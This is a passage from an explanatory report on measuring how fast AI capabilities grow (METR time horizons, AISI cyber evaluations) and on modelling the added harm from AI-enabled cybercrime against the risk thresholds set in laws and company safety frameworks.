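Early warning also requires a lot of data. To detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 23,500 independent attempts per model. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.8% takes about 1,400. Automated tests can include that many attempts, but human trials can't.

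X can't keep doubling, because it would pass 100% just before year 10. If its odds doubled instead, X would never reach 100%, but the two paths are almost identical until year 5, when they reach 3.2% and 3.1%. Early data therefore can't show when growth will start to slow. Y can't keep rising in a straight line either, since it would reach 100% in year 18.

### Skills that seem to appear suddenly

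A growth ratio is undefined while a success rate stays at zero. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which smaller language models lacked and larger ones had, and which nobody could predict by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these sudden gains came from the choice of metric. Most had appeared on tests that gave no credit for a partly correct answer.

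Suppose a task has ten independent steps and a model must get all of them right. If its success rate per step rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. Steady progress on the steps therefore produces little change in whole-task success at first, then a large increase.

Later debate was mostly about whether changing the metric would always smooth the curve. Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tasks, models performed no better than chance until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even when the metric gave partial credit. For risk, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, because an attack can complete every step but the last and still fail. Evaluators can report both kinds of score, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* does for a simulated 32-step attack on a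 corporate network. A later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI also plots the average number of steps completed, which can show progress in models that never finish.

### How a time horizon works

A percentage score is of little use once models solve nearly everything on a test. A time horizon has no maximum, so it can keep rising as long as evaluators can add longer tasks. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, developed the measure for software work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals are first timed completing most of the tasks, and experts estimate how long the others would take. METR then runs a model several times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% horizon is the task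 length, in human time, at which that chance is 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, and models usually finish them much faster than people do.

The curve is a logistic regression:

log odds of success = β × log₂(h / t)

Here t is the time a task takes people, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR's average slope is about 0.6. At that slope, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8, and the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

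If the slope doesn't change, doubling the horizon h adds 0.6 to the log odds at every task length. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals is therefore equivalent to log odds that rise in a straight line over time, but people find minutes and hours easier to understand than log odds.

### Nine benchmarks

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied this method beyond METR's own software tasks. It used published scores on nine benchmarks, with an extra parameter for guessing on multiple-choice questions. Where scores existed for separate tasks or difficulty levels, METR estimated both the horizon and the slope. Where a benchmark had only an overall score, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and looked for the horizon that would produce that score.

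The best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, competitive programming, mathematics contests and science questions, and these horizons doubled every 2 to 6 months. Horizons for computer use, in which a model operates websites and desktop programs, were 40 to 100 times shorter but doubled at similar rates. Tesla's self-driving system improved by only about 0.6 doublings a year, though METR used a different method for it. Growth was at least roughly exponential in every domain.

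Even within the faster group, the rates differ widely. Doubling every 6 months multiplies a horizon by 4 in a year, and doubling every 2 months multiplies it by 64. The self-driving horizon grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year.

Domains with equal doubling times can also have very unequal gains. The next table shows success rates, calculated with a slope of 0.6, for horizons that start at 2 minutes for computer use and 100 minutes for coding and double every four months for a year.

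| | Computer use | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon at the start | 2 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 50% horizon after a year | 16 minutes | 800 minutes |
| Gain in minutes | 14 | 700 |
| Gain in doublings | 3 | 3 |
| Success on 30-minute tasks | 9% to 37% | 74% to 94% |
| Success on 8-hour tasks | 0.9% to 5% | 20% to 61% |

Coding and computer use grow equally fast in doublings and in log odds, but coding gains 50 times as many minutes. On 30-minute tasks, computer use gains more percentage points (28 against about 20), while on 8-hour tasks coding gains more (40 against 4). An analyst who wants to know where AI will soon make a harmful task feasible therefore needs to know how long that task is.

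A constant ratio between horizons also means a constant delay. A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, or just under two years at four months per doubling. METR likewise described computer use as about two years behind. That delay might shrink abruptly if its cause is narrow. METR cites a finding by the creators of OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, that 75% of failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks.

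The data have serious limits. Several benchmarks had no timed human attempts. For one set of mathematics problems, METR estimated human times from how long a test-taker should spend on each question. Some public leaderboards omitted leading models, which can distort a trend. METR also suspects that people build benchmarks in domains where they expect progress soon. If so, the benchmarks would overstate growth in other domains.

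The assumed slope affects the growth rate because the number of doublings equals the change in log odds divided by the slope, β. If log odds rise by 1.2, a slope of 0.6 implies two doublings and a slope of 1.2 implies one. METR found that assuming a slope of 0.6 exaggerated the growth on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, where the true slope was much steeper.

On some tasks, the time a human needs hardly predicts whether a model will succeed. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that trend would give a time horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but this figure reflects the weak link between video length and difficulty more than the model's ability. METR left video out of its main comparison for this reason.

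### Newer estimates for software and cybersecurity

Researchers have since estimated horizons for cybersecurity. AISI uses the 80% horizon and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model processes. In a separate study, the safety research firm Lyptus Research tested ten professionals and used the 50% horizon, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

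| Estimate | Domain | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cybersecurity | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, from 2024 | Cybersecurity | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, from METR's data | Software | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

AI performance seems to be growing faster in software than in cybersecurity, but the difference is within the uncertainty. AISI found that its February estimate for cybersecurity stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model it left out, and that range includes the software figure. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either cybersecurity trend predicted.

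AISI could not tell how much better, because its tasks were too easy. Only six of them take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. Time horizons have no upper limit in theory, but the difficulty of the available tasks limits how long a horizon AISI can measure.

METR had the same problem with software. In an analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but at about 7 hours when it excluded publicly available tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled. The better results on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper, which lowered the estimated success rate on long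 tasks.

Growth rates are more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number changes the gain in minutes but not the doubling time. An error that grows with task length would change both, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR introduced such an error by giving harder tasks to more skilled people.

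The choice of tasks also affects estimates of growth. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied growth in a year from about 10-fold to 17-fold.

Growth on benchmarks may also differ from growth in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's. If these ratios were constant, horizons on internal tasks would have the same doubling time as METR's trend, but Naam argues that the ratio at OpenAI rose between June and October 2026. If so, horizons on real work are growing more slowly, as well as being shorter.

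Biology is harder to place on this scale. METR's nine benchmarks include science questions but no laboratory work, and METR listed ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, only as a candidate for future analysis. The time a person takes may be a poor guide to the difficulty of laboratory work, because much of that time can be spent waiting for cells to grow. A time horizon for biology would need evidence that longer tasks are harder for models, and even a reliable one would measure capability rather than harm.

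### Ability scales

Item response theory, which test designers use to score exams, can measure progress without human completion times. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task from the pattern of successes and failures. In the simplest version, the log odds of success equal the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. Raising a model's ability by 1 multiplies its odds of success on every task by 2.7, so its success rate would go from 1% to 2.7% on a hard task and from 50% to 73% on a medium one.

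The zero on this scale is arbitrary, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Abilities of 1 and 2 would become 11 and 12, so it makes no sense to call the second model twice as capable. Differences between abilities stay the same, and so do the ratios of those differences, so we can say that ability rose twice as fast this year as last year. As Cotra (2026) describes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress requires this kind of comparison.

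Differences have this meaning only if a single number captures each AI system's ability and a gain in ability raises the log odds equally on all tasks. Comparing domains also requires an assumption about how their scales relate, because analyzing each domain separately gives each its own scale. For example, a gain of 1 corresponds to 1.7 doublings of the horizon if the slope is 0.6, but only 0.8 if it is 1.2.

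Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used item response theory to check whether equal multiples of METR's time horizon are equal gains in ability. Using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they related task difficulty to the logarithm of human completion time with a flexible curve instead of a straight line. The curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new curve also predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's method.

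If two domains improve equally fast in ability, the one whose horizon is passing through a flat stretch will seem to be growing faster. Nguyen and Fithian studied only software tasks, so computer use and cybersecurity may not have a flat stretch in the same place.

Nguyen and Fithian's results don't overturn METR's trend. When they plotted the abilities themselves and rescaled them, the points almost matched METR's original horizons. METR's figures may therefore measure ability better than they measure the length of task a model can complete. They also warn that the relationship between time and difficulty could change for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the longest in the data.

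METR has since added such tasks, in an update that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single ability score would hide this weakness, because a model could gain several points by improving at code while its judgment stayed the same.

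## Adding up harm across domains

An AI system may improve quickly in a domain where few people attempt anything harmful, and slowly in one where attacks are common and damaging. Expected harm accounts for these differences, so analysts can use it to compare how much harm AI adds in each domain.

### From attempts to harm

A pathway is one particular way for harm to happen, such as ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock up a company's data and demand payment. The expected harm from a pathway in a year is:

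expected harm = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm per success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% of them succeed, and each success does $500,000 of damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, the expected harm becomes $30 million, so AI adds $20 million. For several pathways, the analyst does this subtraction for each one and sums the results:

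harm added by AI = Σ (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

The subscript 1 means with AI and 0 means without it.

The factors multiply because each one acts on the result of the others. A higher success rate, for example, applies to the extra attempts as well as the original ones. In the example, 1.5 times as many attempts and twice the success rate give three times the harm, whatever the baseline. Of the $20 million increase, more attempts alone would have added $5 million and a higher success rate alone $10 million. The other $5 million is an additive interaction, which comes from the two changes combined and can't be assigned to either one alone.

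Harms from different pathways can be added because they are separate losses. If harm triples in one pathway and doubles in another, the total could rise by any factor between two and three, depending on how large each pathway was to begin with. Relative effects can therefore be used in the calculation, but the total needs an absolute unit such as dollars or deaths. The sum is also correct only if the pathways don't overlap. If stolen passwords lead to a ransomware attack, an analyst who lists the damage under both password theft and ransomware counts it twice.

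The probability of success is often a product too. An attack with several required steps succeeds only if every step does, so its probability of success is the probability of the first step, times the probability of the second given that the first succeeded, and so on. If AI makes each of five steps 1.2 times as likely to succeed, the whole attack becomes 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, times as likely to succeed. If each step started at 50%, the attack's probability of success would rise from 3.1% to 7.8%.

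A single very hard step can still block the pathway. Suppose four steps each have a 50% chance of success and a fifth has a 0.1% chance. If AI made the first four certain to succeed, the whole attack would be 16 times as likely to succeed, but its chance of success would still be only 0.1%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies this reasoning to biology, where AI has so far helped more with information than with physical work and practical skill. It treats the remaining barriers as something to monitor, because AI design tools and laboratory automation are starting to lower them.

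Attackers can complete some steps in more than one way. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance, the step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. Doubling the chance on one route raises this to 28%, only about 1.5 times as high. A calculation that includes just one of the routes would understate the risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that this could happen at two of the six stages in its model of a biological attack.

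### Averages of ratios and ratios of totals

Suppose AI multiplies the yearly harm by 10 in a small domain and by 1.1 in a large one.

| | Small domain | Large domain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm without AI | $1 million | $10 billion | $10.001 billion |
| Harm with AI | $10 million | $11 billion | $11.010 billion |
| Added harm | $9 million | $1 billion | $1.009 billion |
| Ratio | 10 | 1.1 | 1.10 |

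Total harm rises by only about 10%, and 99% of the increase is in the large domain. The average of the two ratios is 5.55, which might wrongly suggest that AI has made the world more than five times as dangerous.

The ratio of the totals is also an average of the domains' ratios, weighted by each domain's share of the harm without AI. The small domain has 0.01% of that harm, so its tenfold increase barely affects the result. A simple average gives both domains the same weight, so it depends on how the analyst draws the boundaries between domains. Splitting the small domain into ten parts, each with a tenfold increase, would raise the average ratio from 5.55 to 9.2 without changing the total harm.

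A high ratio in a small domain can still be an early warning. If harm in each domain kept growing at its current yearly rate, the small domain would overtake the large one in the fifth year.

### SaferAI's nine cyberattack models

In December 2025 SaferAI, a research organisation, published estimates for nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The scenarios range from amateurs sending phishing emails to state agencies stealing military designs. Ransomware against companies and sabotage of electricity networks each have two scenarios, which differ mainly in whether the target is small or large.

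The models split N into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year. The baselines come mostly from data on the preceding two or three years, when criminals made little use of AI. SaferAI then asked how each number would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular tasks on two cybersecurity benchmarks.

Human experts answered this question for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence for 50 combinations of factor and benchmark task. They discussed their answers in a workshop, then revised them. For the other scenarios, SaferAI prompted a language model to answer as five different experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

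A simulation then combined the answers. Each run picked one expert, drew a value for every factor from the range that expert considered plausible, and multiplied the values. Many runs gave a distribution of yearly harm. SaferAI reports the main results as the mean harm with AI divided by the mean baseline harm.

With the AI systems of October 2025, estimated harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Phishing had the largest multiple, because AI can write personalised emails and collect information about the recipients. Estimated harm was higher still when SaferAI assumed an AI system that could solve every task on both benchmarks. No factor was the main cause in every scenario. SaferAI divided the increase between factors on a log scale, which avoids having to split an interaction. In the earlier example, this method would assign 37% of the increase to the extra attempts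 and 63% to the higher success rate.

Estimated harm from espionage and ransomware against large companies fell below the baseline. SaferAI attributes this partly to the language model's prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to how it expressed uncertainty. Its ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the mean. For example, a 90% chance of $1 million in damage and a 10% chance of $100 million have a mean of $10.9 million. An estimate that gave only the most likely value, $1 million, would look like a reduction in harm of more than 90%.

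The simulated experts were also more cautious than the human ones. For ransomware against small companies, their probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so the increase in total harm estimated by the human experts could be more than ten times as large. If the gap varies between scenarios, even the ranking of scenarios by their multiples could be wrong.

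Some critics doubt the factors can be estimated separately. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post about SaferAI's models, pointed out that attacks might multiply once they became very profitable, and that defenders who lost too much money would improve their defences. SaferAI's researchers agreed, and said that treating all the parameters as independent was a limitation. But they were not convinced that asking experts directly for the total would be better, because each might imagine a different scenario.

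When factors depend on each other, multiplying their averages can make the total too low or too high. Suppose AI is equally likely to leave attackers at 100 attempts with a 10% success rate or to take them to 200 attempts with a 20% success rate. The two cases give 10 and 40 successes, an average of 25, but multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate gives 150 × 15%, or 22.5. If more attempts instead led to better defences and a lower success rate, multiplying the averages would overstate the harm.

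SaferAI warns against using its exact numbers for decisions but suggests that the results could help with setting priorities. The multiples are not enough for that, because the scenario with the largest multiple may not add the most dollars. The baseline that *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* works through in detail, again for ransomware against small companies, shows how much the dollars can depend on a scenario's scope:

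10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Recovery costs make up about four-fifths of the damage from each successful attack, and ransom makes up the rest. The scenario covers only ten criminal groups. Doubling its harm would add $102 million, while a 1% increase in a domain with $500 billion of yearly harm would add $5 billion.

### An illustrative total for cybercrime

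*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July 2026, gives enough numbers to rank pathways by both absolute and relative increases in harm. It divides $500 billion of yearly cybercrime damage among ten pathways, adjusting their baselines to add up to that total, then estimates how the damage would change if the public could use an AI system as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. The estimates rely on assumptions about how many attempts AI would add and how often those attempts would succeed. The authors chose the parameters to illustrate the method, so the results are not forecasts. The table combines the four pathways for the most skilled attackers, and its ratios are calculated from the dollar figures.

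| Pathway | Baseline | Added by AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | $80 billion | $19.2 billion | 1.24 |
| Business email fraud | $85 billion | $15.0 billion | 1.18 |
| Ransomware against larger companies | $100 billion | $12.0 billion | 1.12 |
| Ransomware against small companies | $55 billion | $8.3 billion | 1.15 |
| Common malware | $40 billion | $7.2 billion | 1.18 |
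| Data theft from larger companies | $50 billion | $6.0 billion | 1.12 |
| Four pathways for the most skilled attackers | $90 billion | $0.2 billion | 1.00 |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion | 1.14 |

Phishing ranks first on both scales. Common malware is roughly tied for second by ratio but ranks fifth in dollars. Ransomware against larger companies ranks third in dollars, though its ratio is one of the lower ones among the first six pathways.

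The baseline for ransomware against small companies is about 540 times as large as SaferAI's, because it covers 500,000 attempts a year instead of 2,000 and assumes a higher success rate. Applying SaferAI's multiple to the larger baseline would require evidence that AI helps the other attackers as much as it helps SaferAI's ten groups.

The calculation counts only the extra attempts that AI makes possible. The general formula also includes any increase in the success rate of existing attackers. If they succeeded as often as the new attempts in the first six pathways, AI would add about $164 billion of harm instead of $68 billion. Ransomware against small companies would come first on both scales, with $36 billion of added harm and a ratio of 1.65.

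A large gain in capability can have a small effect on total added harm. In AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview succeeded in 6. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses these rates for the two pathways that involve breaking into larger companies. Tripling the success rate triples the added harm in those pathways, from $6 billion to $18 billion, but raises the total by only 21%, from $55.9 billion to $67.9 billion.

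The 60% success rate is doubtful. Multiplying the estimates for the separate steps in SaferAI's ransomware scenario gives 8.4%. At that rate, those two pathways would add $2.5 billion, for a total of about $52 billion. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* does not resolve the disagreement.

The total also depends on who can use the AI system, and so does each pathway's share of it. The calculation multiplies the added harm in each pathway by an assumed measure of exposure, which is 1 for ordinary public access. If anyone could download and modify the system, exposure would be 2 and the added harm would be $136 billion. If the developer admitted only vetted users, exposure would range from 0.001 for the least skilled attackers to 0.09 for the most skilled, who could more easily pose as legitimate customers. The added harm would then fall to about $0.3 billion, and about half of it would come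 from attacks on larger companies, compared with 27% under public access.

Defenders can use AI too, but the calculation assumes that they get no benefit from it. If defensive AI cancelled half the added harm from phishing, malware, email fraud and ransomware against small companies, the total would fall to $43 billion.

### Uncertain baselines

One objection to harm totals is that the baselines are too uncertain. The $500 billion figure comes from a 2026 estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that interval, the added harm in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* ranges from about $14 billion to $136 billion, while the ratio stays at 1.14. The ratio is constant only because the calculation assumes that AI's effect is proportional to the baseline, so its constancy doesn't show that it is more reliable. Anyone deciding how much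 to spend on defence still has to account for the uncertainty in dollars.

A limit stated as a percentage has the same problem. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, includes a possible rule of acting when AI is believed to raise cybercrime by 10%. That increase would be $50 billion a year at the central estimate, but could be anywhere from $10 billion to $100 billion across the 90% interval.

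An uncertain baseline doesn't always make the ranking uncertain. In the example with a small and a large domain, the small domain's tenfold increase would add as much harm as the large domain's 10% increase only if the small domain's baseline were $111 million instead of $1 million. Analysts can calculate this break-even point and judge whether their estimate could be that far off. An error by a factor of 111 would be surprising for cybercrime as a whole, but less so in biology, where Righetti's 90% ranges for the yearly risk of an epidemic span factors of seventy or more.

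Adding up harm is harder in biology because sophisticated attacks are so rare that analysts can't observe any of the three factors. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* therefore doesn't calculate a total for biology. More expert opinions could make the estimates more precise, but analysts have no past attacks to check those estimates against.

Some baselines are zero, which leaves no ratio to estimate. This would be the case if amateurs never attack a certain kind of target today but could with AI. The added harm is still defined, since it equals all the harm from the new attacks, but SaferAI notes that estimating it from scratch is a different problem from adjusting an existing number.

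### Rare disasters

Rare events can dominate expected harm. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $1 trillion disaster has an expected harm of $1 billion a year, but ten years of records would have a 99% chance of showing no harm. An analyst who relied on those records would leave the domain out of the total.

Even an ordinary crime can have a small chance of causing extreme harm. SaferAI's simulated experts estimated that, with the AI systems of late 2025, ransomware against small companies would most likely cause about $103 million in harm a year, but 5% of the simulated values exceeded $1.7 billion. Those 5% contribute at least $87 million to the mean. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* says that people find it hard to judge such extremes intuitively. It recommends modelling them separately and suggests that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability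 that harm exceeds a certain amount.

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports both kinds of figure. GovAI surveyed cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters about data-damaging worms, which are programs that spread between computers without human help. It asked them to suppose that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop the kind of exploit that only elite attackers can develop now. Under that assumption, their median forecast of the chance that a worm would do at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The expected damage is still useful because the probability counts a $10 billion attack and a $500 billion attack equally.

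### What a single total leaves out

Some harms have no common unit. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* measures cyber harm in dollars and biological harm in casualties. Analysts can convert deaths into dollars with the value of a statistical life, which governments use to decide how much to spend on safety, but people disagree about the right value. If one domain adds $1 billion of damage and another adds 50 expected deaths, the second is worse only if each death is valued at more than $20 million. An analyst can report this break-even value and leave the judgement to others. If one domain adds more of both kinds of harm, it is worse whatever value is used.

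A dollar total can also miss harm within a single domain. The $500 billion estimate includes spending on defence but excludes stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. SaferAI counts only economic damage, although one of its historical examples is the Vastaamo breach, after which a hacker blackmailed therapy patients. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* limits the approach to harms with a definite chain of events, so it leaves out gradual changes such as labour market disruption.

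Expected harm is also the same for a thousand losses of $1 million as for one loss of $1 billion. Many people would consider the single loss worse, for example because it could overwhelm the institutions that help victims recover. An analyst can account for this by raising the harm from each event to a power above 1 before adding. With a power of 1.2, the single loss counts about four times as much as the thousand smaller ones combined. In the cybercrime table, ransomware against larger companies, at $4 million per success, would then replace phishing, at $10,000 per success, as the pathway where AI adds the most harm. The choice of power is a value judgement, and someone could argue that losing a home is just as bad for a family whether or not a thousand others lost theirs on the same day.

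Totals can also hide harm to small groups. Suppose AI raises the yearly risk of a serious fraud from 1% to 5% in a community of 10,000 people, and from 1% to 1.01% in a population of 10 million. This adds 400 victims a year in the community and 1,000 in the larger population, so ranking by total harm puts the larger population first. But each member of the community faces an increase in risk 400 times as large. Someone who thinks that nobody should bear too much risk for the benefit of others would protect the community first. Reporting each group's absolute risk per person alongside the total makes this conflict visible.

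### Many novices or a few experts

Researchers disagree about whether AI adds more danger by helping many novices or by helping a few experts. There are more novices and they have more to learn, so AI can raise both the number of attempts they make and their success rate by large ratios. Experts start from a higher success rate and may do far more damage when they succeed.

Suppose 1,000 novices and 10 expert teams each make one attempt. AI raises the novices' success rate from 0.1% to 0.5% and the experts' from 20% to 25%. This multiplies the novices' rate by 5 and the experts' by only 1.25. On average, AI adds four successes by novices and half a success by experts, so helping the experts does more harm only if each expert success is more than eight times as damaging as a novice's.

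In the cybercrime calculation, 73% of the added harm comes from the two least skilled of five tiers of attackers, which seems to support the view that novices matter more. But this result depends on the assumption in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that AI attracts less skilled newcomers to the most difficult attacks, where nearly all of them fail, and doesn't make the existing elite attackers more successful. Those elite attackers cause $90 billion of the baseline harm. If AI made them succeed 20% more often, it would add $18 billion, as much as it adds in both pathways that target larger companies.

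SaferAI's models show no consistent pattern by skill level. The human experts who discussed ransomware thought AI might help weaker criminal groups most, but some doubted this would matter much, because the strongest groups probably carry out most attacks. Among criminals who sell access to companies' networks, the top eight sellers account for 80% of listings. The average improvement across groups would therefore be a poor measure of the total increase in harm, since each group's weight depends on how much harm it already does.

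Evidence from human trials is still limited. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026) describes a significant gap in knowledge about how the growing risk is distributed among attackers, especially those below expert level. To help fill that gap, AISI commissioned RAND to run an uplift trial with less skilled participants.

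## Risk thresholds: limits on total risk and on added risk

Legislators and AI developers set limits on risk because an estimate of how much harm AI adds doesn't determine how much is acceptable. They have to choose whether a limit applies to the total risk or only to the part that AI adds.

### Four kinds of limit

Suppose a new model would raise the yearly probability of a serious attack from 4% to 5%.

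| What the limit applies to | Example | Does the model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Level of risk | At most 3% | No |
| Absolute increase over a baseline | At most 2 points | Yes, the increase is 1 point |
| Ratio to a baseline | At most 1.2 times | No, the ratio is 1.25 |
| Capability | The model can't carry out the attack unaided | Only tests of the model can show this |

Even if the developer withheld its model, the risk would still be 4%, above the 3% limit. A capability limit needs no baseline, so evaluators can check it by testing the model without a control group. But the result doesn't show whether people could get the same help elsewhere.

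Regulators in older industries often limit the level of risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a US aviation rule that failures which prevent a safe flight and landing should happen at most once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries with two limits like these, operators whose risk falls between them must keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

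For a nuclear plant, it hardly matters whether the limit applies to total risk or added risk. Without the plant, the risk of an accident there is zero, so the two quantities are equal. The same is true of a new danger such as an AI system escaping human control. But cyberattacks and epidemics happened long before AI, so the choice matters for them because their total risk includes risk that would exist without AI.

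### Laws and international commitments

California's SB 53 requires AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

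New York's RAISE Act originally set the first figure at 100 people. An amendment lowered it to more than 50, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's summary. LegiPlex's *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session* (2026) dates the amendment to March 2026. The new definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's. A fall in share value doesn't count as property damage.

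The numbers in these laws set a minimum severity but no probability. An attack that would kill 60 people is equally severe whether its probability is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million, and only the words "foreseeable and material" could distinguish the two cases. The laws also leave out harm that accumulates over many incidents. A million separate frauds of $10,000 each would do $10 billion of damage, but none would come close to $1 billion.

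Neither law limits how much risk a developer may create. Large developers define their own thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework but not for exceeding a limit shared by all developers. A developer that commits to less is therefore less likely to break its framework and be penalised.

Both laws set a partial baseline by excluding the risk from information that the public could find in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by saying that a rival's model gives the same one. The exclusion covers only information, so it doesn't apply to a model that carries out a cyberattack. It is unclear whether a web page that reproduces a model's answer would count as a public source.

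At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The passage that Koessler and colleagues quote allows companies to define these thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or conditions of use, and does not specify a baseline.

The EU's system also relies on company frameworks. A developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The Act requires measures against these risks to be proportionate and to take account of severity and probability, but this requirement does not include a numerical limit.

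### What the companies limit

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework sets the threshold for cyberattacks at "sufficient uplift" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The baseline is fixed as a world without generative AI, so the threshold limits the absolute increase in expected harm.

OpenAI limits capability instead. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model can reach the Critical level by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* classifies both levels as having no counterfactual, and notes that a model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. This could happen, for example, if few attackers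 had any use for the model.

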